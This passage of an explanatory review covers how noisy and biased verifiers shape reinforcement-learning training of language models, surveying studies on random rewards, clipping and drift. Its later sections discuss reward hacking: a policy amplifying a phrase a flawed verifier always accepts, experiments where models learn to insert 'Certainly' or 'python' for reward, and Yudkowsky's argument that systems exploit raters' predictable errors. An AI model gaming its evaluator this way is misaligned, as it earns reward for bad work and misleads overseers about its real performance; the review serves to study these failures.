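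The collapse was also much faster than the equation predicts. With a J of −0.1, the initial push should have been less than a tenth as strong as with a perfect verifier, yet the model lost 12.6 points while the one trained with a perfect verifier gained 8. Rad and colleagues suggest a partial explanation. The training program gave a score of zero to any reply over the length limit. If the failing model wrote longer replies, this rule would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

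The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues connect this to the long-run rates, but the verifier without false negatives has the faster long-run rate and still did worse here. The long-run rates describe a policy that is almost always right, so they don't apply to this model, which was almost always wrong.

The standard deviation, σ, explains this better. At 12.8% accuracy, the verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of programs, so σ is 0.19 and the advantage gap is 1.56. The verifier with only false positives accepts 74%, so σ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68. The first verifier rarely accepts a program, and GRPO reinforces rare events strongly. This calculation exaggerates the difference because it assumes very large groups. In groups of eight, the first verifier's push is only about 25% stronger, which fits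 better with a final difference of 1.4 points.

If this explanation is right, false negatives become more harmful than false positives once the policy answers correctly more than half the time. Rad and colleagues' warning that false positives are especially dangerous would then apply to random errors only on hard tasks, and their experiment doesn't test easier ones.

### Larger losses in small models

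El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger drops in accuracy than Rad and colleagues did. They trained small models with Dr. GRPO for ten passes through a set of mathematics problems, flipping verdicts at random and independently for each reply. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% with error-free verdicts, 69.4% with a J of 0.7 and 48.4% with a J of 0.1. Llama-3.2-1B had the largest drop in the study, falling 30.7 points from 65.7% to 35.0% over the same range.

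The same J led to very different losses in different models. With a J of 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, but Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2, the smallest loss in the study. Llama-3.2-3B even did slightly better with a J of 0.3 than with 0.7, and each setting used only one random seed, so differences of a point or two between these runs may be chance.

The KL penalty in these runs had a weight β of only 0.01. Even with a J of 0.1, e^(J/β) is about 22,000, enough to take a model from 20% to more than 99.9%. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the endpoint is lower, but at this weight it is far too close to the perfect one to explain a loss of 30 points. The fixed length of training is a more plausible cause.

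The set-up probably contributed too, because El Mansouri and colleagues left out clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much a single update can change the probability of a reply. In a separate test with 50 updates, adding standard clipping raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy under noise by about six points. The test had no error-free runs for comparison, so some of that gain may be unrelated to noise. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping makes no difference when the steps are small enough. Since it made a large difference here, real training steps may be too big for their equation to describe exactly.

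### Flipping whole questions

Other experiments found that models tolerate a lot of random error. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, with four replies to each. They used no KL penalty and trained with PPO, an older method that estimates the expected score with a second model instead of a group average. They added error by choosing questions at random and reversing the scores of all the replies to them.

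With 40% of questions flipped, the model rose from about 5% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, to a peak of 72.02%. Without flips, it peaked at 75.85%. A 40% flip rate makes both error rates 0.4, so J is only 0.2. At 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed.

The small loss at 40% supports the idea that noise leaves the endpoint almost unchanged, since performance had levelled off within 150 updates. The rate fits less well, because a J of 0.2 should make the average push five times weaker and there is no sign of a fivefold delay. The optimiser, which turns the push into a change in the model, may be part of the reason. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each change by the size of recent ones, which partly offsets a general weakening. Another reason may be that this model needs little guidance. It came within six points of the error-free peak when Lv and colleagues rewarded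 stock phrases of reasoning and ignored the answers, so its score on MATH-500 is a poor measure of how much it learned from a noisy verifier.

Llama-3.1-8B was far less tolerant of random error. Gupta and Joshi note that it collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning, which also limited its performance when there were no errors.

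The equation describes the average push but leaves out the scatter around it, and that scatter may help to explain the collapse. Random errors multiply the push by J but do not reduce the scatter, so the number of updates before the push overtakes the scatter grows as 1/J². When J is 0.4, that takes about six times as many updates as it would without errors. A model that seldom finds a right answer already has a weak push, and the scatter could ruin the model before the push has any effect. J gives the direction of the average push, but the outcome of a single run also depends on how often the model succeeds and how large its updates are.

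Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of individual replies to do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tried both in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and found the opposite. They trained two models on short Python problems with three unit tests each, and scored each program by the share of tests it passed. They reversed 10% of the results in four ways.

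| What a flip reverses | Qwen3 8B, best score | GLM4 9B, best score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result for a problem | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for all programs in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests, for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, for one program | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips that affected the whole group lowered the score by at most 1.4 points, while flips that affected single programs lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6. The evidence is limited, since most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs and the validation set had 90 problems, but the pattern was the same in both models.

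Plesner and colleagues explain why flipping every score in a group has a fairly mild effect. The flip reverses the sign of each advantage but doesn't change its size. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is multiplied by (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f, which is J. A flip rate of 10% reduces the average advantage by a fifth, whatever the policy's accuracy.

Flipping scores independently does more damage than flipping a whole group together, because it can give different scores to replies that are equally right or wrong. If all eight replies in a group are wrong, reversing every score turns eight zeros into eight ones, and the advantages are still zero. Flipping each score with probability 0.1 leaves the group unchanged only 43% of the time. In another 38% of cases, it makes exactly one wrong reply look right, and GRPO gives that reply an advantage of +2.65. When every reply is right,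 a single reply marked wrong gets −2.65. Rad and colleagues' equation implies that independent flips also slow learning more, because they increase σ. At 95% accuracy, flipping 10% of individual scores halves the speed of learning, whereas flipping 10% of groups reduces it by a fifth.

Plesner and colleagues then varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B. Averaged over two late evaluations, the score stayed within one point of the error-free 0.890 up to a flip rate of 20%, though the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The score was 2.0 points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at flip rates of 40% and above. At 40%, the model could still find the solutions but produced them less reliably. Its chance of solving a problem at the first attempt fell from 81% to 76%, while its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts did not fall.

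Even a 50% flip rate left some useful feedback in these runs. Programs in the wrong format received a fixed penalty that the researchers never flipped, so the model could still learn the format. This penalty may also explain some of the model's tolerance of lower flip rates.

These runs can't show whether false positives do more harm than false negatives. When Plesner and colleagues gave the two errors different rates, they still applied each error to a whole group. In a group with both correct and incorrect programs, if only one kind of error occurs, all the scores become equal and the group provides no training signal. If both occur, every advantage changes sign. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome, so the design can't detect a difference between the effects of the two errors.

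How much improvement is lost seems to depend partly on how the errors are distributed and when training stops. With 30% of groups flipped, Qwen3 8B lost about 5% of the improvement from error-free training, and Lv and colleagues' model lost about the same share with 40% of questions flipped. Both teams compared scores late in training. Rad and colleagues flipped individual verdicts and stopped while accuracy was still rising, and even at a J of 0.7, they lost more than a quarter of the improvement. The models and tasks also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

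Some evidence also suggests that random error can lower the endpoint in a way that neither whole-group flips nor a KL penalty explains. Random errors mostly delayed learning in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, but Gupta and Joshi report that one model, OLMo, also finished lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

### Training directly on preference pairs

Some methods learn from human preferences without a reward model or a training loop that scores new replies. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses a fixed set of reply pairs in which a person has marked the better one. It trains the language model to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. If random error swaps the labels in a share ε of the pairs, the average signal is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, as it is when a verifier makes both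 kinds of error at rate ε.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove how many swapped preference labels such methods can tolerate. Their theorem covers DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, in a simplified setting with only two possible replies and two groups of examples with opposite preferences. Within each group, the model's internal representations cluster around one direction. The theorem covers early training, before the loss has changed very much. This period is relevant in practice because engineers usually stop fine-tuning long before the model fits its data perfectly.

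If the clusters are far enough apart, the theorem guarantees a low error rate on new pairs, with high probability, as long as

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}.$$

N is the number of pairs, γ measures how tightly each group clusters, and C is a constant. Below the threshold, the error rate is guaranteed to be at most a constant times exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), where d is the number of dimensions in the representation. This limit does not depend on the share of swapped labels, ε. At ε = 0.5, the labels carry no information, and the expected error rate is exactly one half.

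Swapped labels instead raise the number of pairs that the guarantee requires. The condition implies that N must grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same square that appears when comparing push with scatter in reinforcement learning. Going from 10% swapped labels to 40% shrinks the signal from 0.8 to 0.2 and multiplies the required number of pairs by about 16. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human preferences, are wrong or inconsistent. If those errors were random, training would need about four times as many pairs as with clean labels.

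The theorem also implies that the same share of swapped labels does more harm when the two groups are hard to tell apart. Im and Li tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B to judge statements about two attitudes, swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels and averaging ten runs for each setting. The model's representations of the two kinds of statement were more than three times as far apart for one attitude as for the other. Accuracy began to decline steadily at a lower share of swaps for the attitude whose representations were closer together. An instruction-tuned version of the model was also more robust because its representations were better separated.

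The guarantee covers a fixed set of pairs, so the model never changes which replies people compare. In a reinforcement-learning loop, however, the policy's outputs determine what the verifier judges next.

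## What is learned when the feedback carries no information?

A verifier with a J of zero gives training no average direction, but it still accepts some outputs and rejects others. Training updates the policy on every verdict, so the policy changes anyway and can develop strong tendencies that the verifier never favoured.

### Drift

Suppose again that a policy can behave in two ways, A and B, and starts at even odds. This time the evaluator accepts both equally often, so only the random error remains, with a standard deviation of 0.5 per round. The logarithm of the odds then follows a random walk, with the same standard deviation of 5 after 100 rounds as before. One behaviour makes up more than 95% of the output once the odds pass 19 to 1, where the logarithm is 2.94. If Z is a standard normal variable, the chance of this is

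$$P\left(|Z| > \frac{2.94}{5}\right) \approx 0.56.$$

The same calculation gives 24% after 25 rounds and 77% after 400.

Half of the committed runs favour A and half favour B, so an engineer who averaged many runs would find A at 50% and might conclude that training had done nothing. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, accuracy hardly changed when J was zero, but that result is an average over several runs and many problems, so it can't show whether individual runs picked up habits that don't affect accuracy.

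Biologists call the equivalent process genetic drift. Each generation inherits a random sample of its parents' genes, so a variant with no effect on survival becomes more or less common by chance until it disappears or every individual carries it. If the variant makes up a share p of N gene copies, that share changes in one generation by a random amount with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N). With 100 copies, this is 5 percentage points when the variant's share is 50% and 1 point when it is 99%. Rad and colleagues draw the parallel with GRPO, where the group of sampled replies corresponds to the population. Even with a perfect verifier, a policy fluctuates around its average path by an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

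The noise shrinks as the policy nears certainty because GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group. If a verifier judges eight replies at random and all eight show behaviour A, the pushes for and against A cancel exactly. When A is as likely as not, fewer than 1% of groups are uniform. When A makes up 99% of the output, 92% of groups contain only A and can't change A's share. Under the plain policy gradient, the typical random change in A's share, p, is proportional to (p(1 − p))^1.5, which is more than 100 times smaller at 99% than at 50%. A policy can therefore drift into a habit much faster than out of it.

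A language model that has settled on one behaviour may still drift out of it eventually, since it never gives any reply a probability of exactly zero. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a different update rule, which gives rare behaviours a larger push when they occur. Under this rule, with two behaviours and random rewards, the policy on average becomes more one-sided if the more common behaviour's share is below 82.4%, and less one-sided if it is higher. A KL penalty also counteracts drift, because an uninformative verifier doesn't push against it on average.

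### When several answers are equally good

A policy can also commit to one behaviour without any luck. Rad and colleagues consider a prompt with several correct answers that all earn the same reward. Under the plain policy gradient, the commonest correct answer gets the largest push. If y_i is the share of correct replies that give answer i, then

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = \kappa\, y_i\left(y_i - \sum_j y_j^2\right),$$

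where κ is a speed factor that is positive when J is. An answer gains ground only if its share exceeds the sum of the squared shares. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, that sum is 0.38, so only the first answer grows. With 40%, 35% and 25%, the sum is 0.345 and the second answer also grows slightly at first, but the leader's growth soon raises the sum above the second answer's share. The answer that started as the most probable eventually takes over completely. Wrong answers do the opposite, becoming more evenly spread as they die out.

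Suppose half of a model's replies to a geometry problem are wrong in the same way, and the correct half splits 60 to 40 between algebra and a diagram. Solving the equations shows that algebra's share of the correct replies rises to 83% when the model is right 99% of the time, and to 93% when it is right 99.9% of the time, even though the verifier does not reward algebra more than the diagram. Random verifier errors make this take longer, but the split at any given accuracy stays the same, because J scales the rise in accuracy and the shift towards algebra equally.

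The takeover depends on the update rule. The simplified rule in the first section would keep the split between algebra and diagrams at 60 to 40. But even when updates favour no good answer over another on average, sampling noise can remove all but one. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting without a KL penalty, both GRPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, eventually collapse to a single good answer.

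### Committing too early

A learner can commit to the worse option even when its feedback is perfect. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) studies a choice between two options that always give rewards of 1 and 0. The learner uses the natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the option chosen, and subtracts a fixed baseline from every reward. The baseline changes individual updates but not their average. With a baseline of −1, the better option has an advantage of 2 and the worse one an advantage of 1, so choosing the worse option makes the learner more likely to choose it again.

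Suppose the learner starts at even odds with a step size of 0.5. If it chooses the worse option first, the probability of choosing the better one falls to 27%. A second bad choice lowers it to 16%, and a third to 9%. Multiplying the probabilities of choosing the worse option at every step shows that about 24% of learners never try the better one. *Beyond variance reduction* calls this behaviour committal and finds that larger steps make it more likely.

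*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) generalises the idea with a "committal rate". If a learner with committal rate α happens to choose the same action every time, its probability of choosing anything else falls as 1/t^α after t choices. When α is greater than 1, these probabilities have a finite sum, so the learner may never try anything else. When α is 1 or less, the sum is infinite and the learner will eventually try the alternatives, though perhaps not within a practical training run. The paper proves that a learner isn't guaranteed to converge on the best action unless its committal rate for worse actions is small. The plain policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1.

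GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline, so a reply doesn't gain probability merely because the policy sampled it. When rewards are random, however, each reply's advantage is also random, so the policy still drifts.

### Skinner's pigeons

The psychologist B. F. Skinner reported a similar effect in animals in 1948. He placed hungry pigeons in a cage where a hopper offered food at regular intervals, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed distinct habits. One turned anticlockwise between feedings, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner argued that each bird happened to be doing something when food arrived, did it more often afterwards, and was therefore more likely to be doing it when food next arrived. He compared the result to human superstition.

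John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded the birds' behaviour throughout the interval between feedings. Activities in the middle of the interval varied from bird to bird, but nearly all the birds pecked as feeding time approached. Accidental reinforcement could not easily explain the pecking. Early in training, the birds usually had their heads in the food opening when the food came, so reinforcement should have strengthened that behaviour, but pecking replaced it. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the pecking came mainly from what pigeons already tend to do when they expect food.

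Individuals should end up with different habits if those habits come from coincidence, but with the same habit if it comes from an existing tendency. Comparing outcomes in this way also helps distinguish the two explanations in language models trained on random rewards.

### Random rewards for a mathematics model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, using GRPO with a series of increasingly poor substitutes for an answer checker. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training.

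| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The model improved when the researchers rewarded a random 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% of replies, but did not change when they rewarded none. Even if most of the rewarded replies were correct, that would not explain the gains, because GRPO subtracts the group average reward and would therefore have penalised mostly correct replies too.

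The improvement came partly from the model writing code more often. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Random rewards raised this share to as much as 95.6%. The model was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code, compared with 28% when it didn't. If those two accuracies had stayed fixed, the shift towards code would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain.

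Shao and colleagues also changed the style directly by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its score by 15 points with no training, but lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Code is not the whole explanation, however. When the researchers rewarded the wrong answers only if they contained no Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained as much on MATH-500. Adding meaningless placeholder text to the evaluation prompt also raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, according to the *Spurious Rewards* slides (2025).

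Random rewards brought little improvement to Llama and OLMo models, and some got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, the substitute rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

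The runs with different reward probabilities all moved in the same direction, which suggests an existing tendency in the model more than a coincidence. But that tendency doesn't explain why random rewards would bring it out, and researchers disagree about the reason.

### Does clipping create a direction?

Shao and colleagues offered clipping as a hypothesis in the first version of their paper, but by 2026 they presented it in the abstract as the explanation. GRPO usually makes several small updates from the same batch of replies. Clipping limits how far these updates can move the probability of each token (a word or part of a word), typically to within 20% of its starting value.

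When rewards are random, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability are equally likely. Once the probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping blocks further upward pushes but not downward ones, so the average push is downward. The reverse happens once it has fallen by more than 20%. Clipping therefore tends to return probabilities to within 20% of where they started. But a token that starts at 85% can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 102%. It can cross only the lower limit, so its average push is never downward. The same is true of any token that starts above 83%, so clipping favours whatever the model already does confidently.

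To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, one of which was to make only one update per batch so that no token could reach the limit. Within 650 steps, these runs did not reproduce the steady rise in accuracy and code use. Results varied widely between random seeds, some better and some worse, as would be expected from drift. According to the slides, there was little or no improvement on average.

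Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found nearly the opposite. Their unclipped runs of the same model often improved, while some clipped runs declined. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped push on a reply is at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction. They conclude that clipping is too weak to guide learning.

The ratio alone doesn't rule out clipping as an explanation, because the unclipped push averages zero under random rewards, whereas a clipping bias can point the same way every time. A steady push one seventeenth as large as independent noise adds up to more than the noise after about 17², or roughly 290, replies. Chen and colleagues used 2,048 replies in every batch, 16 for each of 128 prompts. However, the factor of 17 is a minimum, so the real bias may be much smaller. The conflicting training runs are stronger evidence against clipping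 as a complete explanation. Because outcomes vary so much between seeds, settling the question would take many more runs with and without clipping in the same set-up.

If clipping does matter, it could also affect training with faulty verifiers. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects article by one of the researchers on *Spurious Rewards*, warns that a buggy verifier may push a policy towards whatever bias the training program contains.

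### Had the model seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that random rewards mainly help Qwen recall answers it saw before. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly and answered only 2% correctly.

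They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. The comparison was uneven, because the correct rewards gave partial credit for close answers, while the random ones were either 0 or 1. The problems also required long decimal answers that the model seldom got exactly right, so training had few good solutions to amplify.

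Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model assigns high probabilities to memorised solutions and that clipping then preserves those probabilities. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

Some of the apparent gain may also be recovery from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each question, substantially lowered the untrained Qwen model's score. Training with the template largely restored the score the model could already achieve without the template.

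### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues instead argue that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. They used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, although training broke down around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen mathematics model did not improve as much, even though its training data may also have included the test. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

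Their theory measures how much of the push towards correct replies random rewards destroy. If n of G replies in a group are correct, the expected loss is

$$E[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

In a group of 16 replies, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models suffer less damage, but the loss is also 1.75 when only two replies are correct. In every case the loss equals the entire push that correct rewards would have given, so the average push towards correct replies is zero for strong and weak models alike. The formula helps to explain why training is steadier when a model is nearly always right, but it does not explain why the model improves.

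Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from that of its replies' quality. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2, saved just before and shortly after it began training on more specialised data, and trained both on the same stored replies with the same random rewards. On replies written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. On replies written by the later checkpoint, the later one gained 13.7 and the earlier one 2.9. Because the rewards were the same, the difference between the checkpoints must come from how they respond to the same updates.

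The test problems were newly generated arithmetic questions, so memorised answers can't explain the gains, though the later checkpoint may have had more exposure to that kind of problem. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. One checkpoint's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, its score never exceeded 23%. The instruction apparently brought out an approach that random updates could strengthen, even though the prompt contained no actual problem.

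The best run is a poor guide to the typical effect, because choosing it requires knowing the correct answers. In another experiment, the later checkpoint started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average, but four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across 12 checkpoints from the same stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points.

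Drift could produce some of these average gains without any bias towards correct answers, because a model that starts at 13.5% has far more room to rise than to fall. If the log odds of a correct answer drifted with a standard deviation of 5, as in the two-behaviour example, average accuracy would rise to about 36%, and most answers would be correct in about a third of runs. But by the same calculation, the earlier checkpoint would rise from 2.5% to about 24%, and it gained only 4.3 points under random rewards. Drift seems to produce large gains only when the model already has a competent way of working that it can adopt as a whole.

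Contamination therefore can't account for every gain from random rewards, even if it inflated the original result on MATH-500. The role of clipping remains unsettled, and Gupta and Joshi note that the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using a random-reward run as a control when testing a new training method. With that control, researchers can credit correct verdicts with 7.7 points of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500, rather than all 29.1.

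## Why do regular errors grow when random ones fade?

Random verdicts, like coin tosses, favour no particular mistake, so training on them gives a policy no steady push towards one. But human raters tend to repeat the same mistakes. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, disagree about how much damage these repeated mistakes do.

### Predictable raters

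Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the pessimistic case in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 20, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If raters tend to trust a confident tone, for example, a system that predicts their ratings as accurately as possible will expect high ratings for confident nonsense. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the raters. His argument is about perfect learning and maximisation, so it doesn't estimate how far an ordinary training run would go in that direction.

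Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* presents both sides of this question. Doomimir, the pessimist, says that because raters will sometimes reward mistakes, training favours "playing the training game", which means modelling how the rewards come about instead of adopting the goal the trainers intended. Simplicia, the optimist, finds this plausible as philosophy but can't reconcile it with the evidence that neural networks learn well from badly labelled data. She asks why biased ratings should lead to death and not to a small loss of performance, if a network can cope with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She allows that both results may be possible for different kinds of system.

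Doomimir never answers this. One comment under the dialogue cites item 20 as the standard reply, and another uses an example from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. In it, a video shows only the text "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". A system that predicts what label a person would give might answer "apple", while one that uses its own understanding of apples would not. Both could give the same labels for every ordinary video, so good results on those videos would not show which kind training had produced.

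### What the label-noise experiments tested

Simplicia's evidence comes from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added up to 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. At the highest noise level, about 11 in every 101 labels were correct, 10 of them by chance, yet the best network still recognised 91% of new digits.

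The explanation resembles the one for random verifier errors. The wrong labels roughly cancel, while the correct ones add up because they are slightly more common than any particular wrong label. But with more noise, the network needs more correctly labelled images. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 when each came with 10 random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with 50.

Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise with a pattern, in which some wrong labels were more common than others. With twenty noisy labels per correct one, performance barely suffered as long as the correct label stayed at least slightly more common than any other. If people give a certain kind of image one wrong label more often than the correct one, a network that learns the most common label will learn the wrong one. The correct label therefore has to be the most common for each kind of case separately,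 a condition that is the counterpart of a positive Youden's J. A verifier can have a high J overall and still accept bad outputs more often than good ones when the outputs contain a certain phrase.

The noise in these experiments could depend on which digit an image showed, but not on anything else about the image. The experiments did not, for example, relabel only the sevens with a crossbar as ones. Rolnick and colleagues also assumed that the noise did not come from an adversary.

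A more basic difference is that the network had no influence over its training images. If 1% of the images had misleading labels at the start, the share was still 1% at the end. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the outputs that the evaluator judges next, so it can make a rare evaluation mistake common.

### How selection raises the error rate

Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a question are right, 1% are wrong but contain a phrase that the verifier always accepts, and 79% are wrong without the phrase. The verifier accepts one wrong answer in 80, so its false positive rate is 1.25% and its J is almost 0.99. Right answers and wrong answers with the phrase both get full marks, so under the simplified rule from the first section their ratio stays at 20 to 1 while all other answers disappear.

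The policy ends up right about 95% of the time, and every wrong answer contains the phrase. The false positive rate has risen from 1.25% to 100% and J has fallen to zero, although the verifier has not changed. Training then stops, because every answer gets the same score. If the phrase had started in 10% of answers, all of them wrong, the policy would have stopped improving when it was right only two thirds of the time.

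If the verifier instead accepted 1.25% of wrong answers at random, the rate would stay at 1.25% throughout.

The ratio does not stay at 20 to 1 under the plain policy gradient, because right answers and answers with the phrase compete like the equally good answers in the previous section, and whichever is more common gains on the other. The phrase would lose on this question, but it would win on a question that the model gets right only 0.5% of the time. This calculation also leaves out the phrase's advantage across questions, since the same phrase can earn a reward on every question, while each question needs its own right answer.

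### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built errors like this into a verifier for decimal arithmetic, with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can always compute the exact answer, so they could track the true reward and the verifier's error rates at every step. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new questions per step and four replies to each.

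The results fall into four patterns. In ideal training, the verifier makes almost no errors. In delayed training, the true reward lags behind the ideal run but finishes at a similar level. In a plateau, the true reward rises and then levels off too low, and in a collapse it eventually falls. The table gives the share of 500 new questions that each model answered correctly at the first attempt.

| Verifier's error during training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
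|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers that are within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

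Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while accepting only the wrong answers that contained "python" lowered it by 85 points. In the "python" case, Qwen stopped solving most questions at all, rather than just solving them less reliably. The share it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 86.2% before training to 4.0% afterwards.

Rewarding "Certainly" did less harm because the model could add the word without changing its arithmetic. It learned to open with the word and then usually worked through the sum correctly. Once nearly every reply contained it, nearly every reply earned the full reward, so the reward no longer pushed the model to improve. Part of the earlier rise to 64.3% may come from answering more consistently, since the untrained Qwen model already scored 53.3% when it sampled its replies less randomly.

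When the model used the word "python" in a solution, it also wrote lines of code followed by an invented output. In one example, it gave −33.05 as the result of a sum that comes to 79.637. Rewarding the word therefore reinforced this whole way of answering.

None of this requires a model to understand its verifier. A policy that writes code a little more often after each reward will collapse without representing the rule that produced the reward. The experiment therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that learners pick up regular errors, but it gives no evidence for Doomimir's claim that they do so by modelling the training process. It also gives some support to Simplicia's guess that both outcomes are possible, since the result depended on which regular error the verifier made.

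The effect also depended on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty rule never applied and the model learned almost as if the verifier were perfect. The effect of writing code also varies between models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in the random-reward experiments, was right more than twice as often when it wrote code, so the same faulty verifier might have harmed it much less.

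### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues propose a measure of whether a trigger goes with good work. Take the n outputs that contain the trigger t, and average the advantages a₁ to a_n that a perfect verifier would have given them:

$$C(t) = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \cdots + a_n}{n}.$$

C(t) is the conditional advantage. Suppose one reply in a group of four is right. With a perfect verifier, that reply has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. If the right reply and one wrong reply contain the trigger, its conditional advantage is the average of the two, +0.58, but if only wrong replies contain it, the average is −0.58.

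The test of the measure used 51 three-word phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's replies. A separate copy of the model was trained for each phrase, with a verifier that accepted any reply containing it. Four of the runs show how the conditional advantage combines with the phrase's initial frequency.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
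|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

The conditional advantages are modest. If the model got each question right 20% of the time, a conditional advantage of 0.21 would mean that replies with the phrase were right about 28% of the time, and one of −0.13 would mean about 15%.

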